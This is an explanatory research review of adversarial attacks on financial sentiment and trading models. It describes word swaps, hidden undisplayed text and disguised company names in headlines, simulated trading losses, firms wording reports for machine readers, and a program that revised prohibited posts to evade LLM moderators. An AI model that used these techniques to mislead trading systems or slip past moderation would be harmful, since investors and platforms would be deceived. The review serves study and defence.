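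A single word can also cause FinBERT to mislabel a statement. A forecast that sales will be between €950 million and €1 billion is neutral, but FinBERT labels it negative when it is reworded to say that sales are expected "to fall between" those figures, although "fall" here only means "lie". A hurried human reader might misread that wording too, so this error is more forgivable than the one about losses.

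Outsiders would struggle to plant such sentences in the news feeds that hedge funds use, as klementoninvesting points out. But a journalist's ordinary choice of words could produce the same errors, and a company chooses the wording of its own announcements.

### When the meaning reverses and the label stays the same

The errors above are cases of over-sensitivity, but a model can also be insensitive and keep the same label when the meaning has reversed. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) describes a way to test for both faults by making a change with a known effect and comparing the model's outputs before and after. For example, the label should stay the same when a synonym replaces a word, but change when "not" turns a good review into a bad one.

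Cioboata and Bildea (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, reversed the meaning of financial statements and gave both versions to FinBERT. They started with 657 sentences from the same three collections that Leippold and Turetken used. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash selected 317 that named a company or other financial entity, included a figure and had a clear sentiment. It then replaced the main financial term in each with a supposed opposite, such as "loss" for "profit" or "cost" for "revenue", and left the numbers and names unchanged.

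FinBERT gave the same label to both versions of 288 sentences, or 90.85%. Cioboata and Bildea call this the attack success rate, counting unchanged labels as successes, whereas Leippold and Turetken counted changed ones. In one example, Neste Oil's operating profit "rose to EUR 145m from EUR 112m". FinBERT still labelled the sentence positive after the swap changed operating profit to operating cost. It correctly changed its label to negative when the clothing company Marimekko's growing operating profit became a growing operating loss.

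A model that relies heavily on the verb would make two kinds of error. It would see a change in meaning when "narrowed" is reworded as "fell", because the two verbs usually have different associations. It would also miss the change in meaning when "profit rose" becomes "cost rose", because the verb stays the same.

The headline figure rests on the doubtful assumption that every swap reverses the correct label. Swapping "profit" for "loss" reverses it in a simple sentence, but revenue and cost are not true opposites. Rising costs are bad news by themselves but often accompany growth, so an annotator might label the new sentence neutral. In that case, FinBERT should still have changed its label from positive, but not necessarily to negative. Other swaps make the meaning unclear, as when a headline about earnings that "Dropped -16%" was changed to be about losses. A sentence may also contain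 other news that determines its label regardless of the swap. Cioboata and Bildea report no human relabelling of the altered sentences, so the number of faulty swaps is unknown.

The rate remains high even with a generous allowance for faulty swaps. If 158 of the 317 swaps did not change the correct label, and FinBERT rightly kept its label for all of them, it would still have kept its label for 130 of the other 159, or 82%. The test also compares FinBERT's two labels only with each other, so if FinBERT mislabeled the original sentence, the same label could be right for the reversed one.

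Cioboata and Bildea write that the swaps were most effective on positive sentences, but their table shows the reverse. FinBERT kept its label for 191 of 213 positive sentences (89.7%) and 94 of 100 negative ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Their explanation, that FinBERT's attention mechanism focuses on verbs and numbers, fits the examples but needs a direct test. They also found that the rate was almost the same whether or not a swap changed the number of word pieces FinBERT splits the sentence into, but that number changed in only about a dozen sentences.

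Changing a real profit to a loss would make a report false, so the experiment mainly tests comprehension. The practical danger is that FinBERT may label a true report of rising costs as good news, even when no one has tampered with it.

### What a wrong label costs

Suppose a fund buys a share when the model labels news positive, sells it short when the label is negative, and does nothing when it is neutral. If good news then raises the price by 2%, the fund earns 2% with the correct label, earns nothing with a neutral label, and loses 2% with a negative one. Compared with labeling the news correctly, misreading it as neutral costs the fund 2 percentage points, and misreading it as negative costs 4.

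FinBERT seems more prone to the more harmful error of changing positive labels to negative. The review reports a rate of over 20% for this error on PhraseBank, while FinGPT's rate stayed below 11% on all three collections. FinGPT more often changed labels to neutral, as it did with 35% of its positive labels on the Twitter collection and 36% on SEntFiN. The review argues that this makes FinGPT's errors less harmful to a trader than the overall rates suggest. That is fair for individual errors, but many smaller errors can do more harm in total. In the example above, 35 positive-to-neutral errors would lose 70 points, while 11 positive-to-negative errors would lose 44.

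Turetken's thesis reports a mean absolute error of 0.67 for FinBERT and 0.48 for FinGPT. If the labels are coded as −1, 0 and 1, this measure counts confusing positive with negative as twice as large an error as confusing either with neutral. The relative gap between the two models is wider on this measure than in their rates of changed labels on PhraseBank or the Twitter collection.

Errors have different consequences for a risk manager who scans the news for signs of trouble. If the model labels a warning neutral, the manager already misses it, so labeling it positive would do little further harm.

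The fund example also assumes that prices move in the direction of the news. Bisharat and Hean compared twelve models' sentiment scores with share prices after 221 earnings announcements by large American companies, and found no significant link between any model's scores and the next day's returns. A wrong label may therefore cost a trader nothing, or much less than the example implies.

### General-purpose models

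Leippold and Turetken attacked only FinBERT and FinGPT, and Cioboata and Bildea tested only FinBERT, so readers have to infer from other tests how current general-purpose models would label the same altered sentences.

On the unanimous PhraseBank sentences in their original wording, Bisharat and Hean measured 93.6% accuracy for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 92.1% for Qwen 2.5, a small open model. FinBERT scored 97.2%, but it had trained on PhraseBank. FinBERT-Tone, a similar model that had not, scored 91.7%. *FinSentLLM* reports between 81% and 93% for GPT-5, depending on the subset. Stronger models have since replaced both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy on the original wording is a poor guide to accuracy after rewording. FinGPT's accuracy, for example, fell from 99.2% when the sentences were reworded.

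The evidence on difficult language is mixed. Kirtac (2026), in *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading*, found that Meta's LLaMA-3 classified news more accurately than FinBERT or a dictionary, and that the gains were concentrated in complex articles where the tone of individual words is misleading. Bisharat and Hean found that general-purpose models generally made more errors than specialised ones on every type of sentence they examined, including those with negation. But several of their specialised models had been trained on the test sentences, so Kirtac's comparison is probably fairer.

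Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, come closest to the reversal test. They used GPT-4.1 to alter 1,826 paragraphs of financial news, for example by turning a rise into a fall, and tested 14 general-purpose models. When the models had to judge whether a single paragraph contained misinformation, the best accuracy was 53.6%, barely above chance. The models could have read the text correctly and still failed, because a report that a share fell by 5% need not contain any sign that it really rose. When they received the original as well, they identified the type of alteration 85% to 97% of the time, but a sentiment model in use has only one version to label.

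## Do companies already word their reports to suit machine readers?

A company can word its reports to try to get a better sentiment score. The best evidence that companies do this comes from *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a study of more than 300,000 annual and quarterly reports that American companies filed between 2004 and 2016. Companies that expected many automated readers formatted their reports to be easier for software to process. After 2011 they also used slightly fewer of the words that finance programs count as negative.

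Luke Ellis, chief executive of the investment manager Man Group, has said openly that he took coaching to avoid words and phrases that trading algorithms might pick up, because they could affect his firm's share price.

### Counting machine readers

American listed companies file their reports on EDGAR, a public database run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC published logs of the downloads up to June 2017. Cao and colleagues treated an internet address as a machine if it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in one day, and also counted any visitor labelled as a web crawler in the logs. They looked at downloads in the first seven days after a report appeared. On this measure, machines made 39% of downloads in 2003 and 78% in 2016.

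A company can't know who will download a report that it is still writing, so the team estimated expected readership from the recent past:

expected machine downloads = ln(average machine downloads per filing over the previous four quarters).

Because of the logarithm, a rise of one standard deviation (1.76) means nearly six times as many downloads.

*Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) points out that a download log entry gives little more than an anonymised address, a time and a file, so it doesn't show whether the visitor read the file. Cao and colleagues accept that their count of machine downloads is an upper limit on machine reading, but they have two reasons to think it tracks actual reading. Five of the ten investment institutions with the most machine downloads were quantitative hedge funds, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. When expected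 machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, the first profitable trade after a filing also came 13 to 22 seconds sooner.

The team then scored each report for machine readability. The score averages five features, including how easily a program can separate tables from text, how easily it can extract numbers, and whether the report contains all the necessary information without outside exhibits. A one standard deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with an increase of up to 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability. If the scores followed a normal distribution, an increase of 0.24 would move a report from the middle to about the 59th percentile. Other downloads, presumably mostly by people, had no clear relationship with the score.

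None of the five features concerns tone, and formatting a table so that software can read it correctly does not mislead anyone. The evidence about wording comes from a separate test.

### The 2011 word list

For years, researchers measured the tone of company reports with a general psychological dictionary from Harvard. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of negative words specifically for financial text. They had found that almost three-quarters of the words listed as negative in the Harvard dictionary, such as "liability", usually aren't negative in a financial report. Their list became the leading word list for sentiment programs.

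The publication of the 2011 word list created a natural experiment, because companies did not choose its timing and could now see which words the programs would count against them. If machine readers influence wording, companies whose reports are heavily read by machines should have cut the listed words after 2011 by more than other companies did. The Harvard list had been available since 1996, so companies had no new reason to cut its words. A general move towards cheerful language should lower the counts for both lists, so a drop in only the 2011 count would suggest that companies were writing for the new programs.

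Cao and colleagues estimated the change with a regression that adjusts for the year and for company characteristics such as size, profitability and debt. They ran it once comparing companies within the same industry and once comparing each company with itself over time. Converted to words per 1,000, the extra change after 2011 for each standard deviation of expected machine downloads was:

| Negative words | Average use | Extra change, within industries | Extra change, within companies |
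|---|---|---|---|
| Loughran-McDonald list | 16.3 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Harvard list | 40.4 | +0.2 (not significant) | +0.5 |

A company with six times the machine readership used about one fewer listed word per 1,000. The new finance-specific list overlaps with the Harvard list, so cutting words from the new list should have slightly lowered the Harvard count. But the Harvard count rose when the team compared each company with itself over time. Some writers may have replaced finance-specific negative words with general ones that the newer programs ignore.

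The paper's claim that heavily machine-read companies avoided the listed words only after 2011 holds for the comparison within industries. The comparison within companies shows a small but statistically significant tendency to avoid them before 2011, a little over a quarter as strong as the later one. Some of this might be due to a draft that Loughran and McDonald had circulated since 2009, although other researchers had cited the work only ten times before 2011. Writers could also tell without a list that a word like "misstatement" sounds bad.

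### Other explanations

Legal advice probably restrained the change in wording more than it caused it. If the lawyers who review these reports had told companies to tone down their language for reasons unrelated to software, the change should have been largest where lawsuits are most likely. Cao and colleagues found that the shift away from the listed words, measured relative to Harvard words, was about 40% smaller in the quarter of industries with the highest litigation risk than elsewhere. Companies whose reports were heavily read by machines also cut back on words such as "could" and "possibly", which a cautious lawyer would be more likely to add than remove.

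A harder problem is that machines download more reports from large companies with heavily traded, volatile shares, and these companies may have changed their writing after 2011 for other reasons. Comparing each company with itself over time removes only the differences that stay constant. To get around this, the team built another measure from the share of people with information technology degrees in the states where a company's investors have their headquarters, which the company's own writing can hardly affect. Companies that scored higher on this measure also had more machine-readable reports. But the data behind it begin in 2011, so it can't be used to compare wording before and after the word list came out, and that result depends on the download counts alone.

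The companies might also have had less bad news. The years after 2011 were a recovery from the financial crisis, and two of the words that became rarer across all filings, "restatement" and "restructuring", name actual events. But the result held when the team adjusted for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives. The Harvard comparison helps less than it first appears to, because most of the Harvard list's negative words aren't negative in finance, so their count would respond only weakly to a real improvement in business. But better business would not obviously make that count rise.

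Clearer writing is a good alternative explanation for the formatting result. Companies that wrote in complex language also tended to have less machine-readable reports, so some companies with more machine-readable reports may have been producing better documents for everyone. An SEC rule phased in between 2009 and 2011 also required machine-readable tags in financial statements. Clearer writing does not explain the change in words well, because it gives no reason for companies whose reports are heavily read by machines to drop the words on one list and keep those on another.

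Cao and colleagues looked for the same pattern after Google released BERT in 2018. Companies with more AI-equipped investors then reduced the share of negative sentences in the section of the annual report where managers discuss results. This is weak support for the main finding. The team left out 2018 and its data ended in 2019, so the period after BERT covers only one year. It also measured tone with a version of FinBERT from 2020, which no company could have used to test a draft in 2019. A company can check a draft against a word list in seconds, but it is less obvious how to write for a model that weighs whole sentences.

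The most plausible explanation for the 2011 result is still that companies were wording their reports for machines, since no alternative easily explains both the timing and the difference between the two lists. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

### Is it deceptive to avoid a listed word?

Rewording a report can correct a word-counting program's error or cause one. "Late" and "restatement" are both on the Loughran-McDonald list of negative words. If a company changes the planned opening of a factory from "in late 2027" to "in the fourth quarter of 2027", the program no longer counts a harmless date as bad news. If the company announces a restatement of its 2012 profit by writing that it has "published new figures for 2012, with profit €4 million below the original", a careful reader learns the same fact, but a program that counts the word "restatement" misses it.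 Only the second edit produces an adversarial example, because the program would have classified the original wording correctly.

This can be defended as legitimate communication because companies have always chosen words with their readers in mind, and they have no obligation to use the words that a crude program handles worst. The figures are still in the report, often in a form that software can now extract more easily. Investors who rely on simple word counts can choose a better method.

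But funds use software because they can't read thousands of reports, so a fact that only a careful reader would notice may never reach them. Language models reduce this problem but may not remove it. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to find a footnote when asked from its ability to use that footnote in a judgement. The motive can also look bad. Cao and colleagues found that companies about to raise outside money, which gain most from a flattering score, shifted away from the listed words more than other companies did. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.07, one-sided test).

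An edit can reasonably be called deceptive if it deliberately moves the program's score further from what an informed reader would think, even if every sentence is true. An edit that brings the score closer to that reader's view is adaptation. Counting words across thousands of reports can't separate the two, because the missing word in every 1,000 could be mostly harmless dates or mostly unwelcome news.

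Share prices offer an indirect clue. Cao and colleagues report that the tone of a filing, as measured by the Loughran-McDonald word list, predicted later returns less well after 2011. This could be because companies changed their wording in ways that made the measure less informative or, as the team acknowledges, because more investors started trading on it, which commonly weakens a published predictor.

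### Since ChatGPT

Companies now write their reports for language models as well as for software that counts words, and they often use language models to help. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* cites a 2025 survey in which nearly 60% of investor-relations staff said they used AI in their work. However, most recent research measures the use of AI to draft reports rather than the wording of reports to suit AI readers.

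*The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes an attempt by accounting professor Keren Bar-Hava to measure the second practice directly. Bar-Hava had ChatGPT and Gemini score 80 management discussions from 20 large American companies, dated 2021 to 2024. Each discussion received one score for signs of writing for machines, such as structured formatting and an impersonal tone, and another for signs of manipulation, such as upbeat language despite poor results. By 2024, more than 60% of the companies scored high on both.

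This is weak evidence. A careful human editor would also produce structured, impersonal text. Companies with poor results had higher manipulation scores, but the definition of manipulation includes being "upbeat despite poor results", a criterion that a profitable company can hardly meet. Bar-Hava is reassured by the close agreement between the two chatbots, but they may share biases.

Two larger studies of AI-written text reach different conclusions about whether it harms investors. *More Than Human* examined earnings calls, in which executives present results to analysts, from 2015 to 2024. Language that appeared to be AI-generated was more positive, but it did not seem to help managers mislead anyone. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead used less of it, and analysts' forecasts tended to be more accurate when calls contained more of it. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study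 of more than 5 million sentences from the sections where companies list their risks. AI-generated sentences rose by 38% after the launch of ChatGPT, and investors seemed to learn less from sections that contained more of them.

Both results could be true. AI help may make an unclear speaker clearer, but it may also remove the specific details that made a risk section useful. *More Than Human* found greater benefits for chief executives with unclear or inconsistent styles. Both studies also depend on software that detects AI writing. A 38% rise implies that the detector was already flagging sentences before ChatGPT existed, and people presumably wrote some of those.

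Investors seem to notice some kinds of wording. *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns* (2026) looked at companies whose earnings had beaten expectations by the most. Their shares rose by an average of 4.38% on the day if managers used the least passive language, and by 2.74% if they used the most. The study interprets this as investors discounting good news when managers distance themselves from it. But managers may also speak more passively when the good result owes less to them or is less likely to last, and investors could be reacting to that instead.

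Investors can also use the same tools to scrutinize management. Fortune (2024) reported on researchers who used GPT-4 Turbo to infer from call transcripts when executives were not being forthcoming. Such scrutiny may improve the reports. In *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting*, Cao found that companies with more machine readers reduced the kinds of misreporting that machines can detect.

Companies may respond to better machine readers by disclosing less. Bertomeu's *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* models investors who use an AI system that sometimes invents information. The system's errors make it easier for a company to stay silent, because investors can't be sure what the silence means. They also make investors trust real disclosures less, which reduces the reward for volunteering them. Bertomeu tested the model using the launch of ChatGPT and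 found results consistent with it. Less disclosure would be worse for investors than a change of wording, since even a careful reader can't recover a fact the company has left out.

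## What does misread news cost investors who trade on it automatically?

In the most detailed simulation so far, altering the headlines about one company on one day lowered a trading system's 14-month return by an average of three to four percentage points. Nobody has documented a real loss of this kind. The simulated loss depends heavily on the trading strategy, and some of it may come from strategies so fragile that almost any disturbance would hurt them.

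### One added post

*A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports what was probably the first experiment of this type. It tested an attack on three models that use past prices and Twitter posts to predict whether a share will rise or fall the next day. The data covered 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. Outsiders can't edit other people's posts, but they can quote them, so the attack added a copy of a real post with one word replaced by a supposed synonym. In one example, a post said details of a restructuring at the mining company BHP were "expected to be filled in on Tuesday". The copy replaced "filled" with "exercised", and the model's forecast changed from a rise to a fall.

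The attack success rate here is the share of correct forecasts that became wrong. The team used two methods to choose the post and the word, and compared them with random changes:

| Model | Random change | Chosen change |
|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 11.8% and 16.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 14.1% and 16.4% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% and 19.7% |

Random changes were surprisingly effective. When the attack on FinLSTM deleted a word instead of replacing it, the chosen changes succeeded 12.1% and 11.6% of the time, no better than random ones. A likely reason is that even the best models of this kind predict the next day's direction correctly only about 60% of the time. Many of their forecasts are probably close to the decision threshold, where a small change can reverse them. Some edits also changed the meaning, as when "Top Buy Stocks" became "Top unsettled Stocks".

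The team simulated an investor who starts with $10,000, buys every stock that Stocknet predicts will rise, and sells a day later. After about two years, the portfolio was worth 75% of its starting value without the attack and 43% with it, a difference of $3,200. Because losses compound with daily trading, an extra loss of 0.11% a day over 500 trading days would be enough to produce that gap. The test data covered only seven separate periods within the two years, so the extra daily loss was presumably higher.

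The strategy lost a quarter of the investor's money without any attack, so few people would have kept using it for two years. The attack may also have had an unrealistic advantage. When Xie and colleagues measured success rates, they attacked only correct forecasts, which a real attacker could not identify without knowing the next day's price. If the trading simulation followed the same rule, every successful attack turned a right forecast into a wrong one. An attacker without that knowledge would also overturn some wrong forecasts and so help the investor. If a model is right 60% of the time and its right and wrong forecasts are equally easy to overturn, 100 successful attacks would create 60 errors and correct 40, a net increase of 20 errors instead of 100.

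### One altered day

Rizvani and colleagues started with a profitable FinBERT-based program that traded ten stocks with a simulated $1 million from February 2024 to April 2025. After trading costs, it returned 19.22% over the 14 months, compared with 7.9% for a version that ignored the news. The team did not compare either figure with the return from holding the ten stocks.

The team tested two alterations that readers could not see. One disguised the company's name so that it looked normal on the screen but the program failed to recognise it and discarded the headline. The other added negative text that a web page does not display but the program still reads. In each trial, the team altered all of one company's headlines on one day and reran the whole 14 months with everything else unchanged. They ran about 8,000 trials, one for each company on each day it had news.

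| | Disguised name | Undisplayed text |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines misread | 99.1% | 65.6% |
| Average change in return | −3.67 points | −3.18 points |
| Worst case | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

On a $1 million portfolio, the average fall of 3.67 percentage points is $36,700. For both alterations, the worst case was changing Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024, which reduced the 14-month return to about 1.5%. These falls are cumulative over the 14 months, although the paper's abstract describes them as falls in annual returns.

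The attack sometimes helped the investor. Disguising Nvidia's name on 29 February 2024 raised the return by 4.58 points, the largest gain for this alteration. Other trials must also have raised the return, because the average change was 4.46 points regardless of direction, while the average net loss was 3.67. Gains contributed about 0.4 points to the 4.46-point average, and since none was larger than 4.58, at least one trial in twelve must have been a gain.

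One day's headlines can affect the result for months. The system averages sentiment over seven days, so when the undisplayed text lowered the average score of nine Nvidia headlines on 1 August 2024 from about 0.50 to −0.89, the seven-day average was about 0.2 lower for a week. If the system then sells a share or fails to buy one, it has a different amount of cash for later trades, which can drift further from those it would have made.

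### Differences between models

The team repeated the test with nine other language models in place of FinBERT. The table shows each model's return without an attack, the average absolute change in return, and the largest drop from either alteration.

| Model | Return without attack | Average change, disguised name | Average change, undisplayed text | Worst fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O3 | 16.8% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
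| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 7.6 |
| O3 Pro | 16.5% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 8.5 |
| 4o | 16.3% | 2.6 | 2.7 | 10.8 |
| 4o-mini-high | 16.1% | 2.6 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| 4o-mini | 15.9% | 3.5 | 3.6 | 14.0 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 15.2% | 3.8 | 3.9 | 15.4 |
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 3.9 | 4.0 | 16.1 |
| FinGPT | 17.0% | 4.0 | 4.1 | 16.3 |
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 4.5 | 3.2 | 17.7 |

The three models specialised in finance earned the most without an attack and were among the most vulnerable. OpenAI's O3 was the most resistant because it often recognised the disguised names. Resistance didn't closely track general ability, since GPT-5 was more vulnerable than O3. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

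FinBERT earned 2.4 points more than O3 without an attack but lost about 3.2 points more when someone disguised a name. On these figures, O3 is the better choice for a fund only if the fund thinks the chance of such an attack during the 14 months is above roughly 75%. However, a gap of 2.4 points over a single 14-month period could easily be luck.

The comparison between models needs checking. For nine of the ten, the published share of days on which the disguised name affected the trading system equals the fall in the model's matching accuracy, to one decimal place. The first figure is based on days in a trading simulation and the second on headlines, so they should not normally match so exactly. The trading figures for those nine models may have been estimated from their accuracy instead of measured separately.

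Backtests of newer language models have another weakness, which is that the training data may include what happened to the share price during the test period. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem and cites *Profit Mirage*, which found that the Sharpe ratios of trading agents (their returns relative to risk) fell by 51% to 62% when the agents were tested on periods after their models' training data ended. The problem may affect the returns for O3 and GPT-5, but it doesn't affect FinBERT's results, because that version dates from 2020 and the price model's training data ended in 2023.

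### Would random changes do as much damage?

Neither team reported how much random changes would have cost the investor. This matters most for the disguised names, because they only make the system miss some news, as a broken connection to the news feed would.

Reading the news added 11.3 points to the system's return over the whole period. Missing one company's headlines for one day removed 3.67 points on average, about a third of that benefit, and changed at least one trading decision in every trial. Ordinary faults would also hurt a system this sensitive, and FinBERT already failed to match about 10% of the unaltered headlines to the right company. The simulated losses may therefore reflect the strategy's fragility more than the attack's strength.

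Most of these disturbances lowered the return, whereas purely random ones might be expected to raise it about as often as they lower it. This could mean that the missing headlines were useful. But the same pattern would appear if the original 19.22% came partly from a lucky sequence of trades, because most changes to a lucky sequence make the result worse. The 8,000 trials can't distinguish between these explanations because they all replay the same 14 months of prices. The team could test them by deleting the same number of headlines at random across companies and days, or by making small random changes to the sentiment scores.

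*Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020), a study of altered price data, found that specially designed changes of 0.02% of a stock's price fooled the models more than 92% of the time. Random changes of the same size shifted the share of fooled predictions by no more than 2%.

In a 2026 study of event-driven stock prediction, Liu and colleagues found a similar gap for text. Their method uses the model's internals to find an addition that changes the label, then a language model rewrites the addition as fluent English. It fooled FinBERT on up to 93.4% of texts in one category. On Financial PhraseBank the average was 92.5%, which dropped to 12.3% when the team replaced the guided search with a random one. The method also reduced the accuracy of nine combinations of financial agent and language model by 36 to 53 percentage points, in one case from 89.4% to 36.2%.

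Despite its title, the study measured labels and accuracy, not trading losses. The team used a language model to rate how natural the altered text was, and an automatic score to measure its similarity to the original, which averaged 0.85. Neither check guarantees that the text kept its meaning, so some of the classifier's new labels may have been correct. The attack was also white-box, meaning it required access to the classifier's internals.

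Misreading the news does not always change a trade. In Ren and colleagues' AutoRedTrader experiment, 69% of fake news items reached a trading agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed what it bought or sold.

Even when a false report changes a trade, the investor may lose little. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, gave trading agents plainly worded false reports. In a two-month backtest on six stocks, with $10,000 of the investor's own money and $10,000 borrowed, a single false report left the agent better off on average, by $30 if the news was good and $125 if it was bad. Wang and Saxena call this economically minor because ordinary market movements are much larger than the effect of one trade.

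The contrast with the 3.67-point average fall supports the idea that the loss depends largely on the strategy, although the two tests also differ in length and type of attack. In *TradeTrap* (2025), coordinated fake news pulled one agent's returns back towards the market benchmark, while an agent with a different design responded quite differently.

### Getting an altered headline into the feed

Professional news feeds are hard for an outsider to access, and Rizvani and colleagues consider tampering inside a news provider very unlikely. They say a headline could instead be manipulated before it reaches the provider. A dishonest company or a rogue editor could write the manipulated headline, or an intruder could change the original on its way from the publisher.

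The researchers also examined several trading platforms and common tools for collecting web text, and found that none fully removed such alterations by default. They warned the platforms' maintainers in September 2025.

This answer is good for firms that collect headlines from public websites but weaker for firms that buy a feed. In the researchers' survey of 27 practitioners, 16 said that data providers prepare the news for analysis or trading, and ten said that an in-house team does. Respondents could choose more than one answer. The researchers do not know whether providers clean the text. In the simulation, they altered headlines after getting them from the provider Refinitiv, so they did not test whether an altered headline would survive the provider's processing.

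The survey also suggests that fewer firms are exposed than its main result implies. Most respondents thought the practice was fairly common in their industry, but only nine said they used or planned to use AI to score news sentiment.

In IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, Dakuo Wang, one of Xie's co-authors, says that an attacker on social media needs only a few hundred fake accounts and no access to an investor's model. Their experiment doesn't support the claim about access, because the team used the models' internals to choose the words and left attacks without such access to future research. It also didn't test whether a firm's filters would accept posts from new accounts. The researchers told IBM that academics had built the three models and traders probably didn't use them directly, though the models were similar enough to those in use that the weaknesses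 might carry over.

### Who would profit?

In these simulations, the attacker earns nothing from an investor's loss, such as the profit a fund misses when it fails to buy a share that then rises. Rizvani and colleagues assume that the attacker only wants to reduce the fund's return. That might satisfy a rival or someone with a grudge, but it is a weak motive for taking a legal risk. The attacker also can't be sure of causing a loss, as the Nvidia example shows.

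To make money, the attacker would have to buy or sell before the fund reacts, and the fund's order would have to move the price. Orders from a $1 million portfolio spread over ten of America's largest companies would hardly move their prices. Wang and Saxena estimate that a small agent with $20,000 to spend would place an order of about $16,000 after reading a false report, and that someone trading ahead of it might earn around $10. To earn $50,000, an attacker would need about 5,000 such agents to react to the same report, and enough money to trade against them.

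These are rough estimates based on a thinly traded share, and the profit per agent would be smaller for a large company's shares. The danger is greater if many funds use the same feed and similar models, because their orders would arrive together. None of these experiments measured how those combined orders would move a real market.

### False headlines that moved markets

After a false report appeared on the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account in April 2013, the companies in the S&P 500 index lost an estimated $136 billion in market value within three minutes, according to Wang and Saxena. Prices recovered within minutes, so the $136 billion was not a permanent loss, but investors who sold near the bottom still lost money. Xie and colleagues cite the hack as a warning but acknowledge that it was not an adversarial attack.

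In September 2021, a false press release claimed that the retailer Walmart had formed a partnership with the cryptocurrency Litecoin, and Litecoin's price briefly jumped. Julian (2026), in *Disinformation*, describes this case and an honest mistake from January 2021, when shares in the company Signal Advance soared because investors confused it with the messaging app Signal. That mistake resembles the matching problem in Rizvani and colleagues' system, although nobody had altered the name to cause it. People can make this mistake as easily as software can.

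In a more recent case, the securities regulator in the Chinese province of Sichuan penalised a private investor in August 2026 for publishing false AI-generated articles about a producer of soda ash, an industrial chemical. 金融界's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026) reports that the investor published 17 articles in November 2023. Some claimed that a boiler failure had halted production for at least six months, and others that an earthquake had damaged the factory. The investor traded soda ash futures while spreading the stories and made 85,000 yuan after fees. The regulator confiscated the profit and fined the investor 400,000 yuan.

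The regulator found that the articles had misled investors and disrupted the futures market, but the news report does not give the size of the price moves. The articles had fewer than 9,000 views in total by the day after each batch appeared, so some of the profit may have come from ordinary price changes.

All of these cases involved falsehoods or mistaken identity, not wording designed to make a program misread a true report. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of such wording causing a trading loss. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because trading firms have little reason to publicise such losses and might not notice them. In most of Rizvani and colleagues' trials the system remained profitable, and a real owner would have no run without the manipulation to compare it with. A firm that keeps the original text of its headlines could search for disguised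 names or hidden text, but a misleading synonym would look like an ordinary choice of words.

An attacker may also have little need for such methods, since plainly worded false reports changed an agent's trading decision in 62% of Wang and Saxena's main tests.

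## How well do moderation systems recognise disguised product claims and scam promotions?

In the most demanding recent test, a program revised prohibited posts over twelve rounds. It got 80.3% of them past leading language models while keeping them readable by its own rating, including 89.8% of those about gambling and fraud. However, the posts had already escaped one moderation system, and the program received more feedback than most advertisers do. There appears to be no comparable public test for investment adverts.

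An attack on a financial sentiment model rewords a text to try to change the model's label while keeping the meaning. Someone disguising a prohibited claim must also make sure that buyers still understand it. For example, if a platform bans supplement sellers from promising that children will grow taller, a seller has to word the promise so that the classifier misses it but parents still recognise it.

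Moderation is also harder than financial sentiment classification. A sentiment model chooses among three fixed labels, but a moderation system has to apply long, overlapping rules that change over time. It can miss a disguised claim, or detect the claim and misapply the rule.

### Disguised claims in online shops

*EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 2,833 texts and 13,961 images from Chinese online shops. The items advertise products in six categories: body shaping, weight loss, height growth, women's health, men's health and health supplements. Experts in advertising law recorded which rules, if any, each item breaks. The models received the rules for the relevant category, which ranged from 614 tokens (word pieces) for body shaping to 3,379 for health supplements.

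An item can break several rules at once, so the team reports two kinds of accuracy. If C is the set of labels that the model gives and G is the correct set, then

full accuracy = share of items for which C and G are identical,

partial accuracy = share of items for which C and G have at least one label in common.

Suppose a listing breaks rules 1 and 2. A model that answers either "1" or "1, 2 and 3" gets partial credit but not full credit. A model that answers only "3" scores zero on both measures, although a platform acting on that answer would still have blocked the listing. Neither measure is therefore a detection rate, and partial accuracy favours models that give many labels.

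| | Partial accuracy | Full accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, text | 52.74% | 31.59% |
| DeepSeek-R1, text | 54.64% | 25.45% |
| Human experts, text | 69.34% | 57.03% |
| GPT-4o, images | 58.47% | 26.96% |
| Claude 3.7, images | 58.79% | 23.42% |
| Human experts, images | 69.20% | 51.41% |

GPT-4.1 had the highest full accuracy on text, and GPT-4o had the highest on images. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

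The scores understate everyday performance because the team removed the easy items. It ran models of various sizes on the material and discarded every item on which they all agreed. This filter probably had a larger effect on the text scores. At most 18,000 items of each type reached it, so at least 78% of the images passed the filter, but the share of texts that passed could be as low as 16%. The filter would also have removed any listing that fooled every model in the same way, though such listings are presumably much rarer than easy ones.

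Even the human experts matched the full set of correct labels on only 57% of the texts. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.69 for text and 0.75 for images. Xu and colleagues conclude from this that the labels are reliable, but researchers usually want at least 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions. Some of the models' apparent errors may be cases on which specialists would disagree.

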